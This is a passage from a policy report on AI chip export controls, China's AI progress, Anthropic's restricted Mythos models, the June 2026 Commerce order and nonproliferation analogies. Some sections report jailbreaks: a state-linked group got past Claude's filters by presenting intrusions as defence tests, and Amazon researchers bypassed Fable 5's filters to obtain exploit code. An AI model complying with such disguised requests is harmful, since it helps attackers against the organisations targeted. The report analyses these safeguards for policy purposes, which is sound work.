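DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Its researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip, performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei's chips delayed one DeepSeek model. The Institute for Progress finds that companies across the Chinese industry also complain about access to computing power.

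Developers' behaviour supports their statements. Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites and the company disputes. According to the documents, the servers belong to a drone distributor whose supplier was part of an online alcohol business. A company with enough ordinary chips would have little reason to rent servers this way.

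Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more confident. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in February 2025 he told Xi Jinping that his worries about advanced chips had eased, and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to be over 70 per cent self-sufficient by 2028. Ren had every reason to reassure China's leader, and he sells the chips that developers complain about. DeepSeek also has reasons to complain, since a shortage excuses a weaker model and might persuade Beijing to allow more imports. Still, the people who train models agree that they are short of chips. The shortage clearly hampers them, but Chinese models remain only a few months behind, so it does not translate directly into lost time.

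DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, the chips that Nvidia designed to fit the first version of the rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Its success with few chips therefore shows what a skilled company could do with chips nearly as good as the banned ones, and is weak evidence for the common claim that the controls failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Brookings commentary from January 2025, which said that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by teaching engineers to economise. But American companies can also copy DeepSeek's published methods and run them on more hardware, so such savings help China less, relative to its rivals, than they appear to.

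### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The stronger version of the objection is that cutting off a customer's hardware can push it to build what it used to buy, much as Britain and China built the bomb themselves when their partners stopped helping. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that American controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that some developers had begun to train models on domestic chips.

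China's AI chip industry is growing quickly. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum, estimates that Huawei's revenue from AI processors rose almost fourteenfold, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected AI chip sales of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would raise its output of Huawei's Ascend processors about 2.75 times during 2026. Futurum expects CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, to reach the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory by 2028, and Chinese AI processors to become self-sustaining in 2027 or 2028.

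Other analysts think China's chip industry is falling further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could shrink to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. McGuire adds that the 950 has less processing power than Huawei's 910C, which could mean that SMIC struggles to make good chips in quantity. David Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, puts the American total for 2026 at 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Huawei's large new data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

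Both descriptions can be correct. Huawei's sales can grow by 60 per cent in a year while its share shrinks, because Nvidia is making more chips and each generation is much faster than the last. Revenue is also a poor measure of manufacturing skill when a company can charge high prices to customers who have no other supplier.

Some of Huawei's apparent progress relied on foreign manufacturing that breached the controls. TSMC in Taiwan made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's 910B chips, which contain one such processor each, and 650,000 of its 910C chips, which contain two. These chips need about 1.9 million processors, so TSMC could have supplied all of them. SMIC probably made some, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. The two chips account for more than three-quarters of the computing power in ChinaTalk's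 total for Chinese-made hardware, so that total is a poor measure of what China can make unaided.

The controls on chips and the controls on machines have also had opposite effects on Huawei. Nvidia held nine-tenths of the market before 2022, so the ban on its best chips gave Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. The limits on lithography and memory then kept Huawei from making enough chips for them. The Institute for Progress argues that selling China H200s would not weaken its chip industry, because Huawei cannot meet demand anyway and the Chinese government will guarantee it buyers. China's restrictions on the H20 fit that argument, since Beijing chose domestic chips when Washington was willing to sell. McGuire thinks Beijing was only bargaining for something better, in which case the refusal would be weak evidence of how China would behave if all American chips were on sale.

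To show that the controls backfired, critics would need to show that they caused enough extra Chinese production to replace the chips they denied. By the shares above, China would have had between three and five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 without controls. It had 2.8 million, including Chinese-made chips and those that leaked through the controls. To make up the difference, its own industry would have had to be between a fifth larger and more than three times as large. So the controls had not yet backfired, unless China's share of world purchases would have fallen below about 14 per cent without them or smuggling was nearer SemiAnalysis' figure than ChinaTalk's.

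Huawei's output would have to rise in the years ahead from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to roughly 15 to 25 per cent, though other Chinese chipmakers could supply part of this. The most telling evidence would be whether CXMT makes modern high-bandwidth memory in large volumes by 2028, as Futurum expects. If it does, the main limit on Huawei's output will disappear. If it does not, Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei trails Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030 is more likely to hold.

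Supporters of the controls have to show a gap in the computing power that Chinese developers can use, including smuggled and rented chips, and show that this gap slows their models. A widening gap in factory output is not enough. Even if the ratio of new chips rose to 20 to one, it would do little for the American lead if half of China's supply came from elsewhere. The rental rule will test the controls when it takes full effect in February 2027. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips and their next models arrive later or weaker, that will be the best evidence so far that the controls buy time. But SemiAnalysis expects the companies to adapt by training inside China and running finished models abroad. If they do this without falling further behind, supporters will have to explain why the companies lost a third of their computing power with so little effect.

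## Restrictions on who may use a model

Unlike the chip rules, access restrictions can take effect within hours. They lose most of their effect once a comparable model is available elsewhere, especially one that anyone can download.

### Five kinds of limit

| Restriction | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Release to selected partners | Ordinary criminals, and most large-scale copying of the model's answers | A partner's careless supplier or dishonest employee |
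| Identity checks | Anonymous and throwaway accounts | Resellers and borrowed identities |
| Bans by country or ownership | Open use by companies in the barred country | Foreign subsidiaries, shell companies and resellers |
| Filters that refuse some requests | Most people who ask for help with an attack | Requests that disguise their purpose |
| Government licensing | A release that the developer would otherwise have made | Models from countries outside the government's reach |

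A developer that runs its own model can also monitor how people use it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. The operators got past the filters by presenting the attacks as tests of defences, but Anthropic still found the campaign. It would have had no usage to monitor if the group had been running a downloaded model. AISI notes that monitoring, filtering and banning users all depend on control over access.

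Filters also block legitimate users, because someone looking for a flaw to repair starts with the same request as someone looking for one to exploit. Anthropic uses small AI systems called classifiers to check Fable 5's requests and answers. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter still receives nothing dangerous. The company thinks no filter is perfect and expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful help.

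### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

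To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which was sensible because an outside group had already reached the model through a supplier. In October Anthropic moved the partners into a standing programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

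### How soon others had a comparable tool

| Date in 2026 | What became available | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on general sale | 2 weeks |
| 9 June | Anthropic's Fable 5, on general sale with filters against hacking | 9 weeks |
| August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with public weights | About 4 months |
| 4 November | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with public weights | Almost 7 months |

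GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview. In tests described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation three times, which no model had done before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. The margins of error overlap, at three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons showed a tie because the testers used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

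Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's advance clearest in writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. It was less sure that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, confirmed one minor vulnerability that it found and thought it no better than their existing tools. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Partners did report many more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but they were also spending far more to find them.

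An attacker shut out of Mythos Preview in April therefore mainly lost access to a model that was better at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 made much of that ability available to download in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro added to it in November. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had one after five months.

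### What defenders repaired in the meantime

Companies that own their code used the time well to fix flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated serious, though Anthropic did not say how many had been fixed in total.

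Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of repairs for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026). The share repaired had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but between those dates Anthropic had sent about six and a half new reports for every repair. Its models had by then flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed about 6,400.

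These counts understate the repairs because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. They also include reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check, some of which will be false alarms. Anthropic said in May that several maintainers were short of time and that some had asked it to slow down.

The security researcher Patrick Garrity is more critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared Anthropic's published records almost five months after the launch. The dashboard showed 421 repairs, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity still considers AI a valuable way to find flaws. His company sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his calculations against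 the public ledger.

On the higher of the two counts, volunteers had fixed about 400 open-source flaws by around the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Many users would not yet have installed the fixes.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger filters, went on general sale. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either version. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

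As far as outsiders know, the government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave no details of the danger in his letter. When the department lifted the order, he wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

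Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the order a misunderstanding. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding set a standard that would halt almost all new releases if applied to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, down to its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was losing sales, so they are not neutral evidence. But they are specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to repeat. If the results are right, the order did not deny anyone the ability that had prompted it.

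On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the order on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models and prompt warnings about serious bypasses.

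### Whether export law covers using a model

The Commerce Department imposed the order through an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

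Mayer Brown thinks the security concern has a factual basis but that the legal step is new in several ways. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The remote-access bill before Congress also suggests that many legislators think the department lacks that power. And the department had never used a regulation aimed at particular countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

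Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of testing the argument in court. The department therefore still has a power that it has used once and that no one has clearly confirmed or struck down.

The government has other ways to influence a release. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review in which developers can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its public release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary this is when the alternative may be a letter like the one Anthropic received. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and shared the list of partners with officials. This is in effect a licensing system without a formal licence, and the developer's other customers, including defenders, get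 access later than the chosen partners.

### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic could not check customers' nationality when it switched both models off, and location does not establish it. A billing address or an internet connection suggests where a customer is, but a rule based on location would wrongly admit a Canadian engineer in Texas and block an American one in Toronto.

Restrictions based on nationality are easier to apply to individual accounts than to requests that come from other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for companies that use the models, points out that many requests are of the second kind. A sales platform, a coding tool or an autonomous agent may call the model for someone the model's developer never sees, and some products switch to the newest model automatically. Every business between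 the developer and the final user would have to know the nationality of its own users. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, according to HSF Kramer, but this covers only its direct customers.

The department dropped the attempt in its exemptions of 26 June, which approved organisations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 along with the rest of the staff. Vetting a few hundred organisations is practical, and it makes employers responsible for controlling their staff, but it cannot work for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the original order had no published criteria and no exemption for allies, which alarmed governments that had considered the supply of American models dependable.

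### Copying through permitted access

Distillation is the main way that capabilities leak when customers can use a model. Glasswing made distillation harder by limiting Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best answers to train Kimi K3. In September 2026, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in an advisory on what they called "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. American officials object to its use on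 a competitor's model against the seller's terms.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

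The dates limit what Moonshot could have gained from Fable in particular. Fable 5 was on sale for about 18 days before Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, three of them in June and the rest from 1 July. A modest number of good examples late in training can improve a model, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on Kimi K3 before Fable existed. Moonshot could have copied older American models for much longer.

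Hacking ability is harder to attribute to copying. Mythos 5 was never on general sale, and hacking requests that Fable 5 blocks go to an older, weaker model. Kimi K3's poor results in writing exploits are consistent with Moonshot having learned from filtered answers. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks less than four months later. Moonshot may have copied general coding skill that also helps with hacking, or its own engineers may have done the work. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the training data.

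Every access restriction also depends on keeping the weights secure. Someone who stole them could run the model without filters or account checks, and the owner could not revoke that access.

### How much time access limits have gained

Without Glasswing, Anthropic might have sold Mythos Preview in April with the filters it then had, which it considered too weak. Counting from April, the restriction delayed criminals' unsupervised use of such a model by about four months if GLM-5.3 is comparable, or almost seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro is. Both figures are upper limits, because even weak filters would have stopped some criminals. The restriction did not noticeably delay OpenAI, which was already close behind.

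Open-weight models also usually trail the leading models in hacking by about four to seven months, although Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. One would expect this match if the delay ends when the next developer publishes something similar, whatever the first developer does. A company that restricts its own model can delay wider access for up to that long, and can lengthen the delay only by giving rivals less to copy.

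The June order cut foreign users off from Fable 5 for at least 18 days. If Anthropic's tests are right, it did little or nothing to delay access to the ability described in Amazon's report. The improved filter was a more lasting result, though Anthropic could have trained it without switching the model off.

Two cases are very little evidence. Both involve one company and one dangerous skill, and they began within ten weeks of each other. The most important outcome, attacks that did not happen, left no record. Neither case shows whether a determined state could get around the restrictions. An intelligence service might have gained access to Mythos Preview through a partner or supplier during those months, and public sources don't show whether one tried.

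## Whether states will do without frontier AI of their own

Most countries that could have built a nuclear bomb never tried, partly because the United States protected or threatened them. If they showed the same restraint with AI, fewer governments and companies would be able to train a frontier model and then publish it or have it stolen. But these countries could still get the technology from others. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb and has none, whereas a country without an AI laboratory can rent an American model or download a Chinese one. A government therefore gives up less by not building frontier AI than by forgoing the bomb, but its restraint also does less to stop the technology from spreading.

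### Assured access in place of a guarantee

A country under a nuclear umbrella relies on another state's weapons. The equivalent in AI would be a promise that an ally can always buy the best models and chips, so that it has little reason to develop its own. Woodward and Rogoyski want such promises to resemble countries' agreements on energy and defence supplies. The supplying government would publish its criteria for cutting off access, consult its allies beforehand, make exceptions for them, and offer a remedy if it broke the terms.

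A promise to supply an ally with AI models should be easier to believe than a promise to defend it with nuclear weapons. A country might lose its own cities by defending an ally, whereas selling the ally a model earns money, and American laboratories get a growing share of their revenue from abroad.

The June 2026 order, which made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, showed that an ally could lose access without any dispute with Washington. The order applied to French and Canadian users as much as to Chinese ones. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president responded that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that another country might cut off without notice.

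It is too early to say that the order pushed allies into building their own models. Most G20 governments had a budget for national AI before June. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the order was an aberration, even though users regained some of their access within weeks, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

In the nuclear case, Lanoszka found that allies trusted written promises less than soldiers they could count. The nearest equivalent in AI is a copy of the model on the ally's own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of a fallback model at home, with enough chips to run it. If an American company gave allies its best weights, no later administration could withdraw that guarantee, which makes it the most credible kind. The United States also has the most reason to refuse it, because it would create more copies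 for thieves to steal, which is what the restrictions are meant to prevent.

They also suggest that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. Since only the United States and China produce frontier models, this means buying from both. That would not fully protect them, because China could stop its companies from publishing their models. In July, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 start-up founders and companies protested, followed by a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta.

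### Pressure on countries that need American chips

The threat of nuclear sanctions worked best on states that relied on the United States and believed it would carry out the threat. Many countries depend enough on American AI to be vulnerable in the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects by CNAS, an American think-tank, which found that about 70 per cent had a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that moves its data from an American cloud company to a national data centre usually still relies on American chips.

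It would also struggle to find another supplier. Winter-Levy judged in *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024) that China was unlikely to export many advanced chips while it could not make enough for itself. Chinese developers are still short of them.

This dependence can lead states to accept restrictions. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips for a planned five-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia has made similar choices, though it had also turned to Chinese partners when Washington restricted its chip purchases. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia formed joint ventures with Alibaba and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which made GLM-5.3.

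But Washington used its influence to decide whom the UAE works with, not whether it builds AI. In the 1970s American officials made South Korea cancel a reprocessing plant, whereas they have agreed to supply the UAE with the AI equivalent. Supporters of tighter control worry that a Gulf government could seize American data centres on its soil if a breakthrough seemed close, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Even without a seizure, a country with a huge stock of chips resembles one that has an enrichment plant but no weapons programme.

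The United States has tried only once to hold back a large number of friendly countries. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy unlimited chips, and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country was limited to 49,901 H100-equivalents until the end of 2027, though approved companies could exceed the limit. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the aim as keeping this middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. It calculates that the limit equaled about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. A typical frontier cluster in 2026 has about 100,000 chips.

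The rule offended governments that had expected better treatment. It put Poland and the Baltic states, which are among the firmest supporters of American security policy, in the same tier as Yemen, along with India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. Malaysia had the most to lose, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, which would have made the country the third-largest host in the world.

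Supporters of the rule replied that few of these countries would have become serious AI powers anyway. CSIS thought this missed the point, because countries resent being forbidden to try even when they have little chance of success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats states unequally, but it divides them by whether they had already tested a bomb and does not rank the rest by how much Washington trusts them.

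Some middle-tier countries in the Gulf and Central Asia gained from the rule, because they had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip and could now buy small numbers without one. CSIS expected the rest to seek promotion to the top tier, but warned that they might instead form their own bloc or turn to open models, which the rule did not restrict. The rule never took full effect, so nobody knows how they would have responded.

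### Treaties without a forbidden line

AI has no counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's line between reactors and bombs. The usual substitute is a limit on the computation used in training, often set at 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers chose this number to identify models that deserve scrutiny rather than models to forbid.

The limit also becomes less effective over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model after two years with an eighth of the computing power, well below the limit. A norm would also be difficult to establish, because leading companies advertise their largest models and millions of people use them at work.

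Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty on chips instead. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import large numbers of the newest chips only if an international agency had checked that the country regulated frontier AI properly. The agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips, which at first would need reports from only six companies. Audits would follow, and then chips with built-in security features, such as a way to confirm their location.

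Belfield thinks chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced chip have three or fewer. He also argues that countries cannot stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make them obsolete.

Belfield's argument about stockpiles looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips between one American rule and the next, and their models are only a few months behind. Belfield also acknowledges that Gulf states might resent the checks and that critics might call the agreement as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He answers that China would at least gain a way to get advanced chips, which it lacks under the present controls, but he expects the agency would probably begin without China.

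Even if the agreement worked, members that passed inspection could still train frontier models, so the treaty would mostly affect how safely countries build AI and keep chips from those that refuse inspection. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz reviews, has a similar design. Participating states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from other countries.

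The history of nuclear diplomacy suggests that the leading powers have to agree first. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast two nuclear proposals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the main powers agree on what stability would mean.

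### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The Chinese and US governments talked about AI several times in the autumn of 2026, but not about persuading other countries to do without it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first dialogue was part of their trade consultations, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September.

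After the visit, China published a list of eight results (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The seventh was an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures but called the technology "super intelligence", a term it said both leaders had agreed to use. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American announcement does not explain what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

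The same Chinese list includes an agreement between the two leaders that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. They made no comparable agreement about what any country must not build in AI, and neither government announced a limit on chips, training or publishing weights.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should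 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

Trump and Xi did not settle their dispute over chips when they met in Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

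These may be early steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. But both already had reason to keep the bomb from other countries. Today the United States is mainly trying to keep AI chips from China, and it has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all. No leading power is proposing that other states give up frontier AI in return for something.

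### Which states might abstain

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the computing power for frontier AI and made all fifty top-ranked models. By their figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The table sorts states by whether they could pay for such a cluster and keep replacing it. The figures for national programmes come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

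| Group | States | Scale of their programmes | Prospect of abstaining from frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a leading laboratory | United States, China | About 90 per cent of frontier computing power | None |
| Could pay for one and is building capacity | UAE, Saudi Arabia, the EU's members together | UAE: about $148 billion invested since early 2024. Saudi Arabia: over $100 billion planned. EU: a target of €200 billion | Uncertain |
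| Could pay for one but has chosen smaller aims | Britain, Japan, India | Britain: £2 billion for public computing power by 2030. Japan: selected fallback models. India: models for Indian languages | Good, while access to foreign models lasts |
| Cannot afford one | Most other countries | Kenya, for example, hosts foreign partners' data centres | Almost certain |

States face obstacles besides money. The EU plans four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, which together would hold fewer than the 550,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 2. The EU would have to import the chips, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the leading two is on a credible path to independent frontier AI.

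Countries that cannot afford a frontier AI laboratory don't need guarantees or threats to make them abstain. They resemble the many states that never considered building a bomb, and restrictions explain little of their restraint. Rising costs will probably keep them out. If the largest training run costs a billion dollars in 2027 and costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, the largest run in 2029 will cost about six to twelve billion dollars.

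Policy matters most for the two groups in between. Britain has strong researchers and could afford a cluster, but its largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, uses only about five megawatts. The government is mainly paying for the ability to run, test and adapt models, and does not claim in its official documents that it will match the leaders. Britain is already doing without frontier AI of its own, much as West Germany did without a bomb. An assurance of access would give it a good reason to continue, while another sudden withdrawal of access would weaken that reason.

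The Gulf states are less likely to abstain by choice. The UAE has the money. Its investments since early 2024 exceed the cost of three one-gigawatt data centres at about $40 billion each, although some of that money went abroad. It lacks a large research workforce and chips that it can buy without American approval. The United States could probably prevent it from building a frontier laboratory for some years by refusing to sell it chips, but currently prefers to sell them.

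This dependence may not last, which is the strongest objection to relying on it. Winter-Levy notes that the American hold over the chip supply depends on current market conditions. If China begins to export good chips in quantity, countries that Washington refuses can buy from China instead. Growth in the computing power used at the frontier may slow as electricity and capital become scarcer, which would give followers time to catch up. Repeated threats also encourage customers to look for other suppliers.

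Dependence could last longer for states that want to stay at the frontier. CSIS cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a chip the UAE buys today would, in five years, have about a sixth of the performance of a new one. A government that lost its supply of new chips, whether because it seized American data centres or for another reason, would soon fall behind.

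But because of the access effect, that government would not need the newest chips to match an older model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that developers in 2026 could spend less than ten million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. A country that abstains now can therefore reach today's level much more cheaply if it changes its mind later.

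## Estimating the delay for each kind of actor

Estimating how long chip controls have delayed China requires a rule for converting a shortage of computing power into months. The rule and the ranges below are this report's own calculations, not published findings. They use published growth rates and the compute ratios already worked out for China.

### From a compute ratio to months

A developer can improve its models by using more chips or by using the same chips more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two in effective compute, which it defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. A company that uses four times as much compute as last year, with algorithms three times as efficient, has increased its effective compute twelvefold.

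Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and that a follower has the same algorithms but only 1/k of the compute. The follower's effective compute is then always 1/k of the leader's. To match a model that the leader trains today, it must wait until its own effective compute has grown k-fold. Since L years of growth multiply effective compute by gᴸ, the lag is the L for which gᴸ = k, or

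L = ln k / ln g years.

If the ratio is k₁ with controls and k₀ without, the delay is the difference between the two lags:

D = ln (k₁ / k₀) / ln g years.

For example, suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that g is 12. A follower with a third of the leader's compute is 5.3 months behind. If controls cut the follower's compute to a tenth of the leader's, it falls 11.1 months behind, a delay of 5.8 months. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the same cut would cause a delay of 10.4 months.

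The delay depends only on the factor by which the controls widen the gap, so raising the ratio from 3 to 6 delays a follower by as many months as raising it from 10 to 20.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on compute is rising faster at the leading companies, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. McGuire estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

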